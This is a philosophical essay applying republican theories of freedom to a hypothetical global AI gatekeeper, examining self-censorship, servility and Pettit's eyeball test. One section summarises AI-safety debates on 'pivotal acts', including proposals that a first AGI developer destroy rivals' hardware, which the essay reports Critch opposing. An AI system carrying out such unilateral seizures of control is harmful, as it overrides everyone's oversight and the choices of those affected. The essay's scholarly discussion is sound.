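# Servility, Self-Censorship and the Eyeball Test under a Global AI Gatekeeper

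## Unchecked power and the idea of a global AI gatekeeper

In political philosophy, republicanism is a tradition of thinking about freedom that runs from ancient Rome through the English, American and French revolutions. (It has no special tie to any modern party of that name.) Its central claim is that people who live at another's mercy are unfree, even if that person never acts against them. Republican writers usually add that people in that position learn to flatter, keep quiet and avoid giving offence.

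They developed these ideas for masters and slaves, and for kings and subjects. The ideas also bear on a possibility that people worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed for some years, in which one company, government or alliance gains the ability to stop or permit AI work anywhere in the world. No such actor exists, so claims about life under one have to rest on argument or on comparison with the smaller dependencies that researchers, firms and states already live with. Some of those comparisons are more informative than others.

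### The kindly master and the doorkeeper

The republican idea of unfreedom began as a legal definition. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, the historian Skinner (2002) traces it to the *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law that divides all people into free persons and slaves. It describes a slave as someone subject, contrary to nature, to another's dominion, whereas a free citizen is in their own power. The definition doesn't require chains, beatings or hard labour. A slave whose master is fond of them, lets them run a shop and come and go as they like, and has never hit them is as much a slave in Roman law as one who works in the mines. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Pettit (2026), a leading proponent of the republican view, agrees that a slave lacks freedom however much latitude the master allows.

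English parliamentarians used this idea against Charles I. They resented his forced loans and his imprisonments without stated cause, but Skinner finds that they were more troubled by the prerogative behind those acts. If a king may take your property or liberty whenever he judges it necessary, you hold them "of grace" and not "of right". By 1642 the dispute had extended to the royal veto. The pamphleteer Henry Parker argued that a king who could defeat any law merely by withholding assent made the whole nation dependent on his discretion. The veto is the closest historical parallel to the AI case, because an AI gatekeeper's power would mostly be a power to refuse.

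The modern vocabulary is mainly Pettit's. *Interference* means removing one of another agent's options, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Blocking a laboratory's chip order would count, and so would falsely telling the laboratory that its order had no chance. *Unchecked power* is the ability to interfere more or less at will, without being controlled by the people affected. *Domination* is the condition of being subject to another agent's unchecked power, whether or not the agent uses it. For example, an employer who could fire employees for speaking out about the government might let everyone talk at election time. The employees would still be dominated, because they could speak only with the employer's permission.

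Older writers called such power "arbitrary", a word that is easily misread. Pettit uses it descriptively to mean "unchecked", so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder uses it wisely and for excellent reasons. Likewise, interference can be morally right and still take away freedom. Showing that the gatekeeper is right about the dangers of AI therefore does not rebut a charge of domination. At most, it would show that the domination is justified.

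The best-known rival account comes from Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". In a line that Skinner quotes, Berlin wrote, "The wider the area of non-interference the wider my freedom." He pictured a free choice as a set of open doors, including doors the person does not want to go through. Including those unwanted doors improved on Thomas Hobbes's account, in which an obstacle counts only if it blocks what a person wants, so that a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

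In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) argues that freedom as non-domination requires open doors and no doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. If there is a doorkeeper, you may walk through whichever door you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. Pettit calls this "standby" control, which its holder keeps in reserve and may never use.

Berlin had considered a similar idea and rejected it. Skinner reports that Berlin thought any claim of lost liberty must point to an intruder or an actual trespass, and that calling mere dependence unfreedom confuses liberty with other things people want, such as recognition. The philosopher Ian Carter later raised a related objection, that republicans may prize only a high probability of continuing to be left alone, which non-interference already covers. Skinner replies that he is concerned with the predicament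 of people who know they live subject to another's will, not with the odds of interference. His reply would be more persuasive if he had not conceded in a footnote that a ruler whom we *know* will never interfere puts us under no constraint. He also suggests there, half-seriously, that the pressure on us equals the probability of interference multiplied by the harm, which would make the odds matter quite a lot.

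Republican theorists also disagree about whether people must know they are dependent to be unfree. Skinner holds that dependence restricts liberty only when the dependent person is aware of it. Pettit holds that someone who learns afterwards that another person had such power over them was unfree all along. He requires awareness only in the agent that holds the power, because an agent that has no idea it could interfere is not, strictly, able to.

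### Pivotal acts

The idea of a single actor with a veto over the world's AI development comes largely from debates about AI safety, especially those about "pivotal acts". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), defines these as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using the term for events that ensure a good outcome for humanity or make one much more likely. They usually meant a step that ends the period of acute risk, during which any careless or malicious developer might build a system that kills everyone.

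One of Arbital's candidates is a limited AI system that prevents any hostile superintelligence from emerging, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Either would presumably leave someone to decide which AI projects may go ahead.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against the most forceful version of the plan, which he has heard from dozens of people. They reason that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. They add that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will eventually build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should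 use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

Critch accepts both premises, with a quibble about wording, but denies that the conclusion follows. A company that close to AGI will already have startling capabilities to show influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation, so the company need not do everything itself by force. Critch argues that even intending to use force does damage, because it attracts staff who see the rest of the world as an adversary and gives rival companies reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, which makes them race harder. Critch thinks humanity should have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. The sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends many acts by many people and institutions instead of one large act.

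Commenters under Critch's first post answered that advocates of pivotal acts have considered regulation but despair of it, and think that "humanity should do this" is no plan if nobody can persuade humanity. This seems to be the crux of the dispute, which is mostly about what institutions can manage in time.

Critch's objections mainly concern the lead-up to the act and the risks of carrying it out. But even if the act worked, nobody got hurt, and the actor had good intentions and kept them, republican theorists would still object to the world that followed.

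### The gatekeeper and its dependents

A *gatekeeper* is an actor whose permission or tolerance others need for their AI work. The global gatekeeper is an imagined actor with this power everywhere. In the scenario, it halted all rival frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems, some years ago. It promises to leave other AI work alone but has interfered with it twice in ten years. No court, electorate or treaty body can make it explain a decision, reverse one, or give up its position.

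A global AI gatekeeper's powers would be fairly mundane. It could control the supply of advanced chips, grant or withdraw access to the strongest models, require licences for large training runs, and inspect laboratories and datacentres.

Access to models is a difficult case for Pettit's theory. He holds that an offer people can refuse adds an option and takes none away, so a gatekeeper that shares its models looks like a benefactor, and one that stops sharing looks merely less generous. But this gatekeeper has also closed down everyone else who might have supplied a comparable model. It seems fair to call withdrawing access interference, because it removes the only option people had.

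*Dependents* are those who need the gatekeeper's tolerance, and three of them will do for testing the arguments:

- a university researcher who needs computing time and access to models for experiments;
- a mid-sized company whose products run on AI models that it does not own;
- a small state that imports all its chips and has begun to run public services on AI.

The company and the state complicate the analysis because republicans ultimately care about people. Pettit assumes that if the domination of a collective body matters, it matters through its effect on the individuals within it. A threat to the state's chip supply would therefore wrong its citizens, and a threat to the company would wrong its staff or owners. Pettit also holds that people who lack the money or skill to take an option are not candidates for freedom in that choice. The university researcher could never have paid for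 a frontier training run, and so has not lost the freedom to do one. The gatekeeper does have power over the researcher's ordinary work, including experiments, papers and the next grant.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the theories differ. Suppose 10,000 dependents are equally exposed and each of the two interferences affected a different one. Each dependent's chance of interference was then about 1 in 50,000 a year. By Berlin's measure, almost nobody outside the halted frontier projects has lost anything. By Skinner's footnote formula, each dependent is under slight pressure, or more if the harm would be ruinous. By Pettit's account, all 10,000 have lived under domination for the whole decade, including the 9,998 with whom the gatekeeper never interfered.

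The promise and the gatekeeper's concern for its reputation seem unlikely to check its power. Pettit allows that social norms and the prospect of being slighted or ostracised can keep the powerful from using certain powers, even without the law. But ostracism restrains people who need the company of those who might shun them, and in this scenario the gatekeeper hardly needs the people who depend on it.

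### A national power to block training

Legislation that would give a government similar powers, though on a different basis, is already under discussion. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to passages quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block both commercial releases and internal training, but only through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules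 in 2027*, interprets the testing and pacing elements together as close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that it judged too capable for its safeguards even without an imminent danger.

These powers overlap with the gatekeeper's, but a government would hold them under a statute and over companies in its own territory, and voters could replace it. It also might not be the only authority. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, whereas the gatekeeper has already stopped its rivals.

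Amodei's worry about arbitrary and secretive decisions is almost the same as the republican one. Whether a defined process would address it depends on details that an outline does not settle, above all whether a blocked company could contest the decision before someone independent. The situation is different for people abroad. Stanton reports that Amodei pairs domestic regulation with strong export controls on chips bound for China and blocks on Chinese remote access to datacentres. A researcher in Shanghai has no vote in the United States and presumably little hope of an appeal there, so a national power that is fully lawful at home is already a partial gatekeeper for that person.

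### Behaviour, character and standing

The effects of depending on a global AI gatekeeper are better considered separately, because claims about them need different kinds of support. The Roman historians whom Skinner follows tended to treat the effects of dependence as a single decline, from caution to flattery to a slavish mindset.

The most modest claim is that dependence changes behaviour. For example, a researcher shelves a paper that might annoy the gatekeeper, a company praises its policies, and a small state votes as the gatekeeper wants. This causal claim can be true even if nobody's attitudes change, and evidence from comparable relationships can support or undermine it.

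A bolder claim is that dependence changes character. On this view, after enough years the researcher no longer notices the shelved papers and has come to feel that people like them have no business objecting. Evidence about conduct alone will not establish this, because someone who flatters out of prudence behaves much like someone who means it.

Another claim is that dependence lowers status: the researcher loses equal standing simply because the gatekeeper could interfere, whatever the researcher does or feels. No survey could confirm this claim, which rests on argument, including Pettit's proposal that free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A researcher who publishes everything and flatters nobody would be a counterexample to any sweeping claim about behaviour, but not to the claim about status.

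## Deference, self-censorship and servility

A researcher who depends on the global gatekeeper for computing time finds a mistake in its latest safety report and keeps quiet. A month later, at a conference, the researcher praises the same report as exceptionally careful. Colleagues can observe the silence and the praise, but not what the researcher believes about his or her own standing.

*Strategic deference* means pleasing a more powerful party, or avoiding offence to it, in order to stay in its favour. *Self-censorship* means withholding speech or work one would otherwise have produced, for fear of how someone else will react. *Servility* is a settled disposition to treat oneself as having lower standing than others.

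Deference, self-censorship and servility often occur together, but they need not. Praising the report is deference without self-censorship. A scientist who drops a topic for fear of angry strangers online self-censors without courting anyone's favour. A thoroughly servile researcher may not self-censor, because it never occurs to them that their objections are worth writing down. This makes servility hard to measure, since a survey of how often people hold back could show *less* self-censorship in a population that had grown more servile.

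### What dependents hold back and what they feel bound to say

Skinner takes his account of how dependence changes conduct from Sallust and Tacitus, two Roman historians who described the decline of the republic and the rule of the emperors. He finds in their work that people who depend on a ruler must avoid saying or doing anything that might offend him, and must also agree with him and praise him.

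Talent can count as an offence under an absolute ruler. Sallust thought that such rulers are more jealous of good people than of bad ones, because they feel another person's virtue as a loss to themselves. Tacitus wrote that under Nero virtue could lead straight to destruction. Talented subjects therefore do best to hide their abilities, but both historians feared that hidden abilities eventually waste away. Tacitus compared this to wild animals forgetting their courage in captivity.

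An AI gatekeeper might have a practical reason for the same jealousy. If its power rests on controlling the supply of chips, a researcher who works out how to train a strong model on a tenth of the usual number weakens that power, even without intending to. Mediocre work doesn't threaten it. The researcher might therefore publish a dull paper and withhold the good one, without ever learning whether the gatekeeper would have minded.

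Skinner's main example of compelled praise is the Roman senate under the emperor Tiberius. According to Tacitus, former consuls, former praetors and many junior senators competed to propose the most abject motions. Even Tiberius, who could not bear public liberty, was disgusted, and used to leave the senate house muttering in Greek, "O men ready to servitude!" Skinner concludes that the senators were under no coercion or threat, and that recognising their dependence was enough to make them do what they thought Tiberius expected.

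Skinner also quotes Tacitus on Lucius Piso, a high priest who never proposed anything servile and spoke with moderation when he had to speak. Piso is evidence that flattery was avoidable, at least for someone willing to say very little. But Tacitus also records that Piso died a natural death, "a rare matter in those times" for a man of his rank. If eminent men seldom die naturally, the emperor doesn't need to threaten anyone in particular. The Roman senate is therefore better evidence about life under a ruler with a violent record than about the effects of dependence alone.

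Biały and Skinner's interview *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian* covers more ordinary cases. Skinner mentions workers without a union, undocumented migrants whose employers can dismiss them at will, and women who lack the money to leave their partners. He also describes a corporation that invests in a poor country and receives low taxes and easy regulation without asking for them. Such favours would be hard to trace to a gatekeeper, since dependents offer them unprompted.

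### If threats limit freedom, does dependence?

Isaiah Berlin could accept every one of these descriptions and still say that the people in them are free but cautious, because nobody stopped them from doing anything. Skinner replies by comparing dependence with coercion. His argument has these steps:

1. People who give in to a threat still make a choice. They review their options and choose differently from how they would otherwise have chosen.
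2. Coercive threats nevertheless limit freedom.
3. People who know that they live at someone else's mercy also review their options, and they too generally choose differently.
4. In both cases the constraint affects conduct in the same way, through the person's own deliberation.
5. So anyone who accepts that coercion limits freedom cannot deny that dependence does so *merely because* the constraint is self-imposed.

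This conclusion is modest. It disposes of one objection and leaves room for others.

Some philosophers reject the premise about coercion. Thomas Hobbes held that fear and liberty are consistent, and Skinner acknowledges in a footnote that several recent writers agree with Hobbes. On this view, a company that withdraws a complaint because the gatekeeper has threatened to cut it off still acts freely. The position is coherent, but most people would find it hard to accept.

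A better objection is that a threat is an act by another person that changes someone's options. A researcher who could safely publish a paper before a threat may lose their laboratory for publishing it afterwards. Dependents may censor themselves even if nobody has changed their options. People also hold back for many harmless reasons. A novelist worries about reviewers, and a nervous guest agrees with the host. If adjusting to other people's likely reactions were enough to make someone unfree, everyone who has ever been tactful would be unfree.

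Skinner can distinguish the gatekeeper from the dinner host, because the gatekeeper could ruin the company without having to answer for it. But then his argument rests mostly on the gatekeeper's power, and the self-constraint looks more like a symptom of that power. This brings him close to a view of Pettit's that he rejects, that people can be dominated without being aware of it.

Suppose a researcher who depends on the gatekeeper knows all about its power and fearlessly publishes everything anyway. The comparison with coercion does not obviously cover this researcher, who has not held anything back. Yet Skinner maintains that awareness of dependence in itself restricts liberty. His best reply is probably that the researcher has faced a pressure and resisted it, just as someone who defies a robber has still faced a threat. That seems right, and it means that what matters is how much pressure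 dependents are under, whether or not they give in.

### When silence pays

Skinner's footnote formula roughly measures this pressure by multiplying the probability of interference by the harm. Even very small probabilities are enough to create it.

The mid-sized company whose products run on the gatekeeper's models is considering whether to criticise a new inspection rule. Speaking up is worth 3 units to the company, and access to the models is worth 500. If it puts the chance of losing access in retaliation at *p*, it expects to lose 500*p* by speaking. It does better by staying silent whenever 500*p* is greater than 3, which means whenever *p* is above 0.6%.

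| Company's estimate of the chance of retaliation | Expected loss from speaking | Gain from speaking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 3 | Speaks |
| 0.6% | 3 | 3 | Indifferent |
| 1% | 5 | 3 | Stays silent |
| 10% | 50 | 3 | Stays silent |

Suppose a thousand such companies each put the chance at 1%. All of them stay silent. The gatekeeper has no critics to punish and no need to threaten anyone. A historian who later searched the archives would find no complaints and no interference, just as if all the companies had liked the rule.

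The companies might also be overestimating the risk. If the gatekeeper would retaliate only one time in a thousand, each of them would do better to speak, but they can't discover this while everyone keeps quiet. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has failed to happen in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. To be that confident that the risk is below 0.6%, a company would need to see about 500 similar critics go unpunished, and the early critics would have to speak without that evidence.

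This also changes how to read the earlier calculation, in which each of 10,000 dependents faced a chance of interference of about 1 in 50,000 a year. That figure averages over all the dependents, most of whom may be staying silent, but a company thinking of criticising the gatekeeper needs to know the risk to critics. If only 20 dependents spoke out during the decade, and both interferences fell on them, the chance for a critic was 10% and the pressure was 50 units. An average rate that seems too low to silence anybody is therefore compatible with strong pressure, and may partly result from it.

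The same calculation applies to flattery. Suppose that the embarrassment of publicly supporting the gatekeeper would do the company 1 unit of harm, and that the company thinks a statement of support would reduce its chance of losing access over the next year from 1% to 0.7%. That reduces the expected harm from losing access by 1.5 units, so the company issues the statement. Once most companies have done so, those that haven't stand out and must praise the gatekeeper just to look normal. Anyone hoping for special favour then has to praise it more warmly than the rest. This may be roughly what happened to Tiberius's senators.

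Skinner concedes that a ruler whom we *know* will never interfere puts us under no constraint, which in the formula is the case where the probability is zero. This would rarely help a real gatekeeper. To get the company to speak, the gatekeeper would have to make it at least 99.4% confident that criticism was safe, and the gatekeeper has already broken its promise of non-interference twice. A gatekeeper that would never retaliate but can't prove it will get about as much silence as a vindictive one. A second supplier would do more good, because a company that could switch would lose only 50 units if it were cut off, and so would speak at any risk below 6%.

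The concession is awkward for Skinner, though, because if the relevant probability is the one dependents believe, a gullible dependent is less constrained than a suspicious one with the same master. Successful propaganda about the gatekeeper's good nature would then make everyone freer. Republicans can hardly welcome that result, and it is a reason to treat the formula as measuring what drives people's behaviour, not how free they are.

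### Does servitude breed servility?

The dependents described so far have only been prudent. The Roman historians went further and held, in Skinner's summary, that servitude inevitably breeds servility. Skinner endorses this principle in the interview, adding, "How could it be otherwise?"

The evidence Skinner cites is thin. Tacitus describes a crowd cheering the emperor Otho "neither for feare nor for love, but onely upon a delight in servility", but he is inferring the crowd's state of mind from its cheers. In 1610 the parliamentarian Thomas Hedley warned that if the king could take people's property at will, their minds would become so abject that they would "use little care and industry to get that which they cannot keep". But declining to work for something you expect to lose is sensible and doesn't require an abject mind. English writers later described European peasants and the Sultan's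 subjects as wholly base and spiritless. Skinner calls the belief behind these descriptions, that only free states produce great deeds, one of the most "vainglorious" legacies of the classical tradition.

Testing the principle requires an account of servility that covers more than bowing and flattering. In *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973), Thomas Hill asks why servility seems to be a moral defect even when servile people sacrifice only their own interests. His examples include an "Uncle Tom", meaning a Black man who defers to white people as his betters, and a wife who defers to her husband in everything. His answer, which he summarises in *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), is that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they have them or because they value them less than they should.

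By this definition, the company with 500 units at stake is not servile. Its managers can know they are anybody's equals and still decide that a complaint about inspections isn't worth the risk. But the definition also refers to undervaluing one's rights, which makes the boundary less sharp. A researcher might keep quiet to protect a laboratory with forty staff, then a few years later to protect a travel grant, and eventually to avoid a slightly cool reception at a party. The researcher never comes to believe they are inferior, but becomes willing to give up their right to object for less and less. One practical test of whether deference has become servility is therefore whether it continues when little is at stake.

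Hill later conceded that his account does not cover every failure of self-respect. People can respect themselves for particular merits and achievements, and they can lack that kind of respect without being mistaken about rights. The researcher who praised the faulty safety report may have no doubts about their equal standing and still feel that they have let themselves down as a scientist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction. It defines servility as regarding oneself as inferior to others, and lists the "self-consciously sycophantic" separately, among people who fail to respect themselves as agents.

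Immanuel Kant thought that nobody could be servile in Hill's sincere way. Cynthia Stark explains in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (1997) that Kant believed rational beings necessarily see themselves as having absolute worth, so someone who grovels must be either pretending in order to win favour or deceiving themselves. He wrote that anyone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when others step on him. Stark argues that Kant was wrong about the facts. Some people sincerely conclude that they count for less, because the institutions and ideologies around them have made inferiority part of their identity as, for example, women or Black people. She adds that calling them irrational risks blaming the victims. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010), by contrast, rejects two arguments that would excuse people in deprived circumstances from blame for their servility.

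If Stark is right, servility is possible, but her explanation of it would not automatically apply to an AI gatekeeper. Her examples involve a doctrine, taught from childhood, that people of a certain sex or race are lesser beings. Control over chips and models comes with no such doctrine. The nearest equivalent might be the gatekeeper's justification for its position, which is presumably that other people are too careless to be trusted with advanced AI. A researcher who hears this throughout their career might come to believe it about themselves. But believing that they are not competent to handle this technology is very different from believing that they matter less than the gatekeeper, and the first belief might in some cases be true.

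Dependence can also damage people's character without making them believe they are inferior. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft wrote that as long as women are absolutely dependent on their husbands they will be "cunning, mean, and selfish". A cunning wife has learned to manage her husband without accepting that he is her superior, and the habit has spread to the rest of her life. Earlier in the book, Wollstonecraft argues that women, like other subject people, come to prefer the pleasures of the moment and eventually to despise the freedom they do not struggle for. For research under a gatekeeper, cunning seems the more likely danger. A generation of scientists could easily become very good at guessing what the gatekeeper wants but less good at science.

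The political scientist James Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), gives the strongest reasons to doubt that deference usually becomes sincere. He opens with an Ethiopian proverb in which a wise peasant bows deeply to a passing lord and silently farts. Scott distinguishes the "public transcript", how subordinates behave in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. Historians who have only the public record will tend to see consent everywhere. Drawing on slavery, serfdom and caste, Scott argues that subordinates' private talk is full of mockery, anger and fantasies of revenge. Mehrvand (2010), in *The Introductory Essay*, finds something similar in the novelist Richard Wright's memoir of the segregated American South, where silence and role-playing served as covert resistance.

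Scott does allow that subordinates might come to accept their position under fairly rare conditions. One is a realistic prospect of eventually joining the powerful. Another is isolation and surveillance so complete that people have nowhere to speak freely. Both are more plausible under an AI gatekeeper than they were on a plantation. Many researchers would presumably hope to work for the gatekeeper, which would have the best models and the most computing power. And if people drafted their private messages with its models, the gatekeeper might be able to read their hidden transcript.

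A hidden transcript may not protect self-respect for a lifetime. The Black American leaders Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois disagreed about this at the start of the twentieth century, in a debate that Bernard Boxill examines in *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976). Washington held that people who can do nothing about a wrong should keep quiet and wait for an opportunity, because protesting would only be a servile appeal for sympathy. Du Bois replied that people who never openly express their outrage will eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they work against injustice in other ways. Boxill sides with Du Bois and adds that people have reason to protest in order to *know* that they respect themselves. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) quotes a passage making the related point that fighting back can affirm people's equal status even when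 they see no prospect of justice.

Boxill's addition implies that after fifteen years the silent researcher may no longer be able to tell whether their silence is still prudent, because they have never done anything that a servile person would not also have done. An occasional small protest would settle the question, though it would do the researcher some harm. Still, a person can be unsure whether they are servile without being servile, and Du Bois's prediction about the long run is an empirical claim that the argument does not establish.

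The economist Timur Kuran describes how a view that people only pretend to hold can become a sincere belief without anyone changing their mind. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants under perceived social pressure. In the short run, private opinion survives. Kuran uses this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed so suddenly in 1989. Many people had been hiding their opposition, and each person who revealed it made it safer for others to do the same. But preference falsification also removes arguments from public discussion, so people who grow up hearing only the approved view may never think of the opinions their parents were afraid to express.

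The most plausible way for servility to develop under a gatekeeper seems to be from one generation to the next. Researchers who remember the time before the gatekeeper may flatter it for decades while privately resenting it, but their students will hear much more of the flattery than of the resentment. Because this process takes a generation, a gatekeeper that had held power for ten years would probably have many strategic flatterers and few servile ones. Kuran's account also implies that older researchers could prevent the effect fairly easily by talking candidly to younger ones in private.

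Psychologists have tested a faster mechanism, in which people come to believe what they have been induced to say. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students spend an hour on extremely dull tasks and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received 1 dollar later rated the tasks at +1.35 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with −0.05 for those who received 20 dollars and −0.45 for those who had not told the lie. Festinger argued that 1 dollar, unlike 20, was too little to excuse lying, so the poorly paid students reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been quite interesting.

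If that explanation is right, it supports the Roman historians. People who flatter under an explicit threat can blame the threat and keep their private opinions, but people who flatter a gatekeeper that never threatens anyone have no such excuse and may come to believe what they say. A large replication by David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, casts doubt on this. Its 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories wrote essays, most of them against their own views. The theory predicts that participants who felt free to refuse would shift their attitudes more than those who felt they had little choice, but they did not. Writing against their own view did shift participants' attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay. So professing an opinion may well pull people towards it, but there is little reason to think that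 gentle pressure does this better than harsh pressure.

Studies of people who actually depend on authorities are more relevant. Jojanneke van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost (2011) found in *More than Fair* that people who depended more on an authority tended to regard it as more legitimate, even after accounting for how fairly they thought it behaved. This is some evidence that dependence affects sincere attitudes and not only behaviour. But people can regard an authority as legitimate and still regard themselves as its equal, as most people who respect their country's courts presumably do. None of these experiments measured whether people came to think they had lower standing than others, and none lasted nearly as long as a career. The Roman principle therefore remains unproven, and the word "inevitably" is almost certainly wrong.

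### What the ruler stops hearing

The English parliamentarians whom Skinner studies thought that arbitrary rulers inevitably end up surrounded by flatterers and have little hope of hearing frank advice. They worried more that nobody under such a ruler would do anything brave or public-spirited, but the loss of frank advice is the worry that a gatekeeper has selfish reasons to share. Advice can dry up without anyone's character changing, because people need only keep quiet out of prudence.

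Suppose the gatekeeper thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw in its newest AI system, and asks an outside expert to look. The expert would notice such a flaw nine times in ten and would never raise a false alarm. If the expert is frank and reports nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 1.1%. But if the expert depends on the gatekeeper and reports only one in nine of the flaws they notice, hearing nothing reduces the probability only to about 9.1%. A gatekeeper that mistakes the deferential expert for a frank one will therefore underestimate the probability of a flaw by a factor of about eight. Consulting more experts helps less if they are all afraid of the same thing.

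Self-censorship would also suppress warnings about the gatekeeper's own systems more than warnings about other people's. The gatekeeper's position rests on the claim that other people's AI work is dangerous, so it would presumably welcome reports of reckless projects elsewhere. Dependents would have good reason to make such reports, and perhaps to exaggerate them. Reports of flaws in the gatekeeper's own systems would embarrass it and would therefore be rarer. Because it has halted its rivals, those systems are likely to be the most capable in the world, so an unnoticed flaw in them could do the most damage.

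We can't expect individual dependents to fix this out of self-interest. The company that puts the chance of retaliation at 1% expects to lose 5 units by reporting a flaw. It bears that loss alone, so it is reasonable for it to stay silent, even though fixing the flaw might be worth millions of units in total to everyone else.

Instead of relying on volunteers, a gatekeeper could test its own systems and employ its own critics, which would help with flaws it already knows to look for. But its employees depend on it even more than outsiders do, and they too need to believe that bad news is safe to deliver. The gatekeeper could also pay for warnings. With a reward of 10 units for each confirmed flaw, speaking would be worth 13 units to the company instead of 3, and the company would report flaws at any risk of retaliation below 2.6%. Rewards work less well for warnings that nobody can confirm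 in advance, such as that the gatekeeper is moving too fast or has misjudged which research is dangerous, because the gatekeeper itself decides whether the critic was right.

The gatekeeper could guarantee that critics will keep their access, but dependents would have no more reason to believe this than its original promise of non-interference. They would have more reason if a court or another body outside the gatekeeper's control could enforce the guarantee, but the gatekeeper would then no longer have unchecked power over its critics' access. Tiberius despised flatterers, but he never gave up his unchecked power over critics, and his contempt did not make honesty safer.

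## The eyeball test

Republicans need a way to tell how much protection against other people's power is enough, because complete protection is impossible. Any passer-by could push you into the road, and a theory that called everyone who faces such a risk unfree would be useless. Pettit proposes the *eyeball test*, which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear the others' power to interfere or to defer because of it. He has reworded the test several times, and the changes affect who would pass it under a global AI gatekeeper.

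### How the wording changed

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) describes free people as able to look others in the eye, with no need to live in fear of them or in deference to them, but does not yet make this a test. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), the test had a name and a role in the theory. *Republican Justice* (Southwood 2015), a review of that book, explains that we are to imagine what it would take for people to meet each other's gaze with no need "to bow or scrape, toady or kowtow, fawn or flatter".

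That wording is about conduct, which would be a weakness on its own, since some people flatter everybody however well the law protects them. But in another version in the same book, the test is whether other people's power to interfere gives anyone a *reason* for fear or deference. *Just Freedom* (2014) keeps the focus on reasons and makes an allowance for timid people. In a passage quoted in David V. Johnson's Bookforum review, Pettit requires that people have no such reason, "absent excessive timidity or the like".

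The 2024 version requires a *good* reason that comes from an imbalance in the power to interfere. In 2026 Pettit drops the word "imbalance" and specifies that the power must be over people's basic liberties, meaning the choices a society must protect equally for everyone if its members are to count as free persons. Under the current test, a person passes if they are secure enough in their basic liberties that nobody's power to interfere with those liberties gives them good reason for fear or deference.

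How the person actually feels or behaves makes no difference to the result, as four cases show.

| Person | Fearful or deferential? | Good reason, from someone's power to interfere? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timid person with strong legal protection | Yes | No | Passes |
| A defiant person at a master's mercy | No | Yes | Fails |
| A person who doesn't know that they have a master | No | Yes | Fails |
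| A well-protected person who flatters a rich aunt | Yes | No | Passes |

### Manners, timidity and patronage

Pettit accepts that looking people in the eye is rude in some cultures, and says that eye contact merely stands for a kind of mutual respect that should appeal everywhere. A doctoral student who lowers their gaze before a professor therefore passes the test if the professor cannot wreck the student's career at will. An intern who calls the chief executive by first name and looks them in the eye may still fail if the chief executive could dismiss the intern for any reason or none.

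Timidity is a harder case, because someone has to decide when fear is excessive. Suppose a good reason means a prudent one. If the university researcher has as much at stake as the company that was thinking of criticising the inspection rule, silence is prudent at a 1% chance of retaliation, and the researcher fails the test. At 0.1%, silence is timid and the researcher passes, although the gatekeeper has the same power in both cases. On this reading, a gatekeeper or a slave-owner who was even-tempered enough would dominate nobody.

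Pettit can't mean this. In his 2026 paper he distinguishes two grounds for worrying about another agent, the probability that it will interfere and the fact that it has you in its power, and he considers the second a ground for concern however small the probability. In a lecture that Derpmann and Schweikard (2016) published in *Philip Pettit*, he adds that freedom has to survive changes in what other people want you to do. So the better question is whether the researcher would have good reason for fear *if the gatekeeper became hostile to them*. The answer is no for most neighbours, because a hostile neighbour still has to reckon with the police, but yes for a kindly master.

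The lecture also limits which changes count. People can't complain that they are unfree merely because others would interfere with them after turning into monsters. This gatekeeper has already interfered twice, without any such transformation, with work it had promised to leave alone. That record weakens the possible defence that only a complete change of character would lead such a scrupulous organisation to punish a critic.

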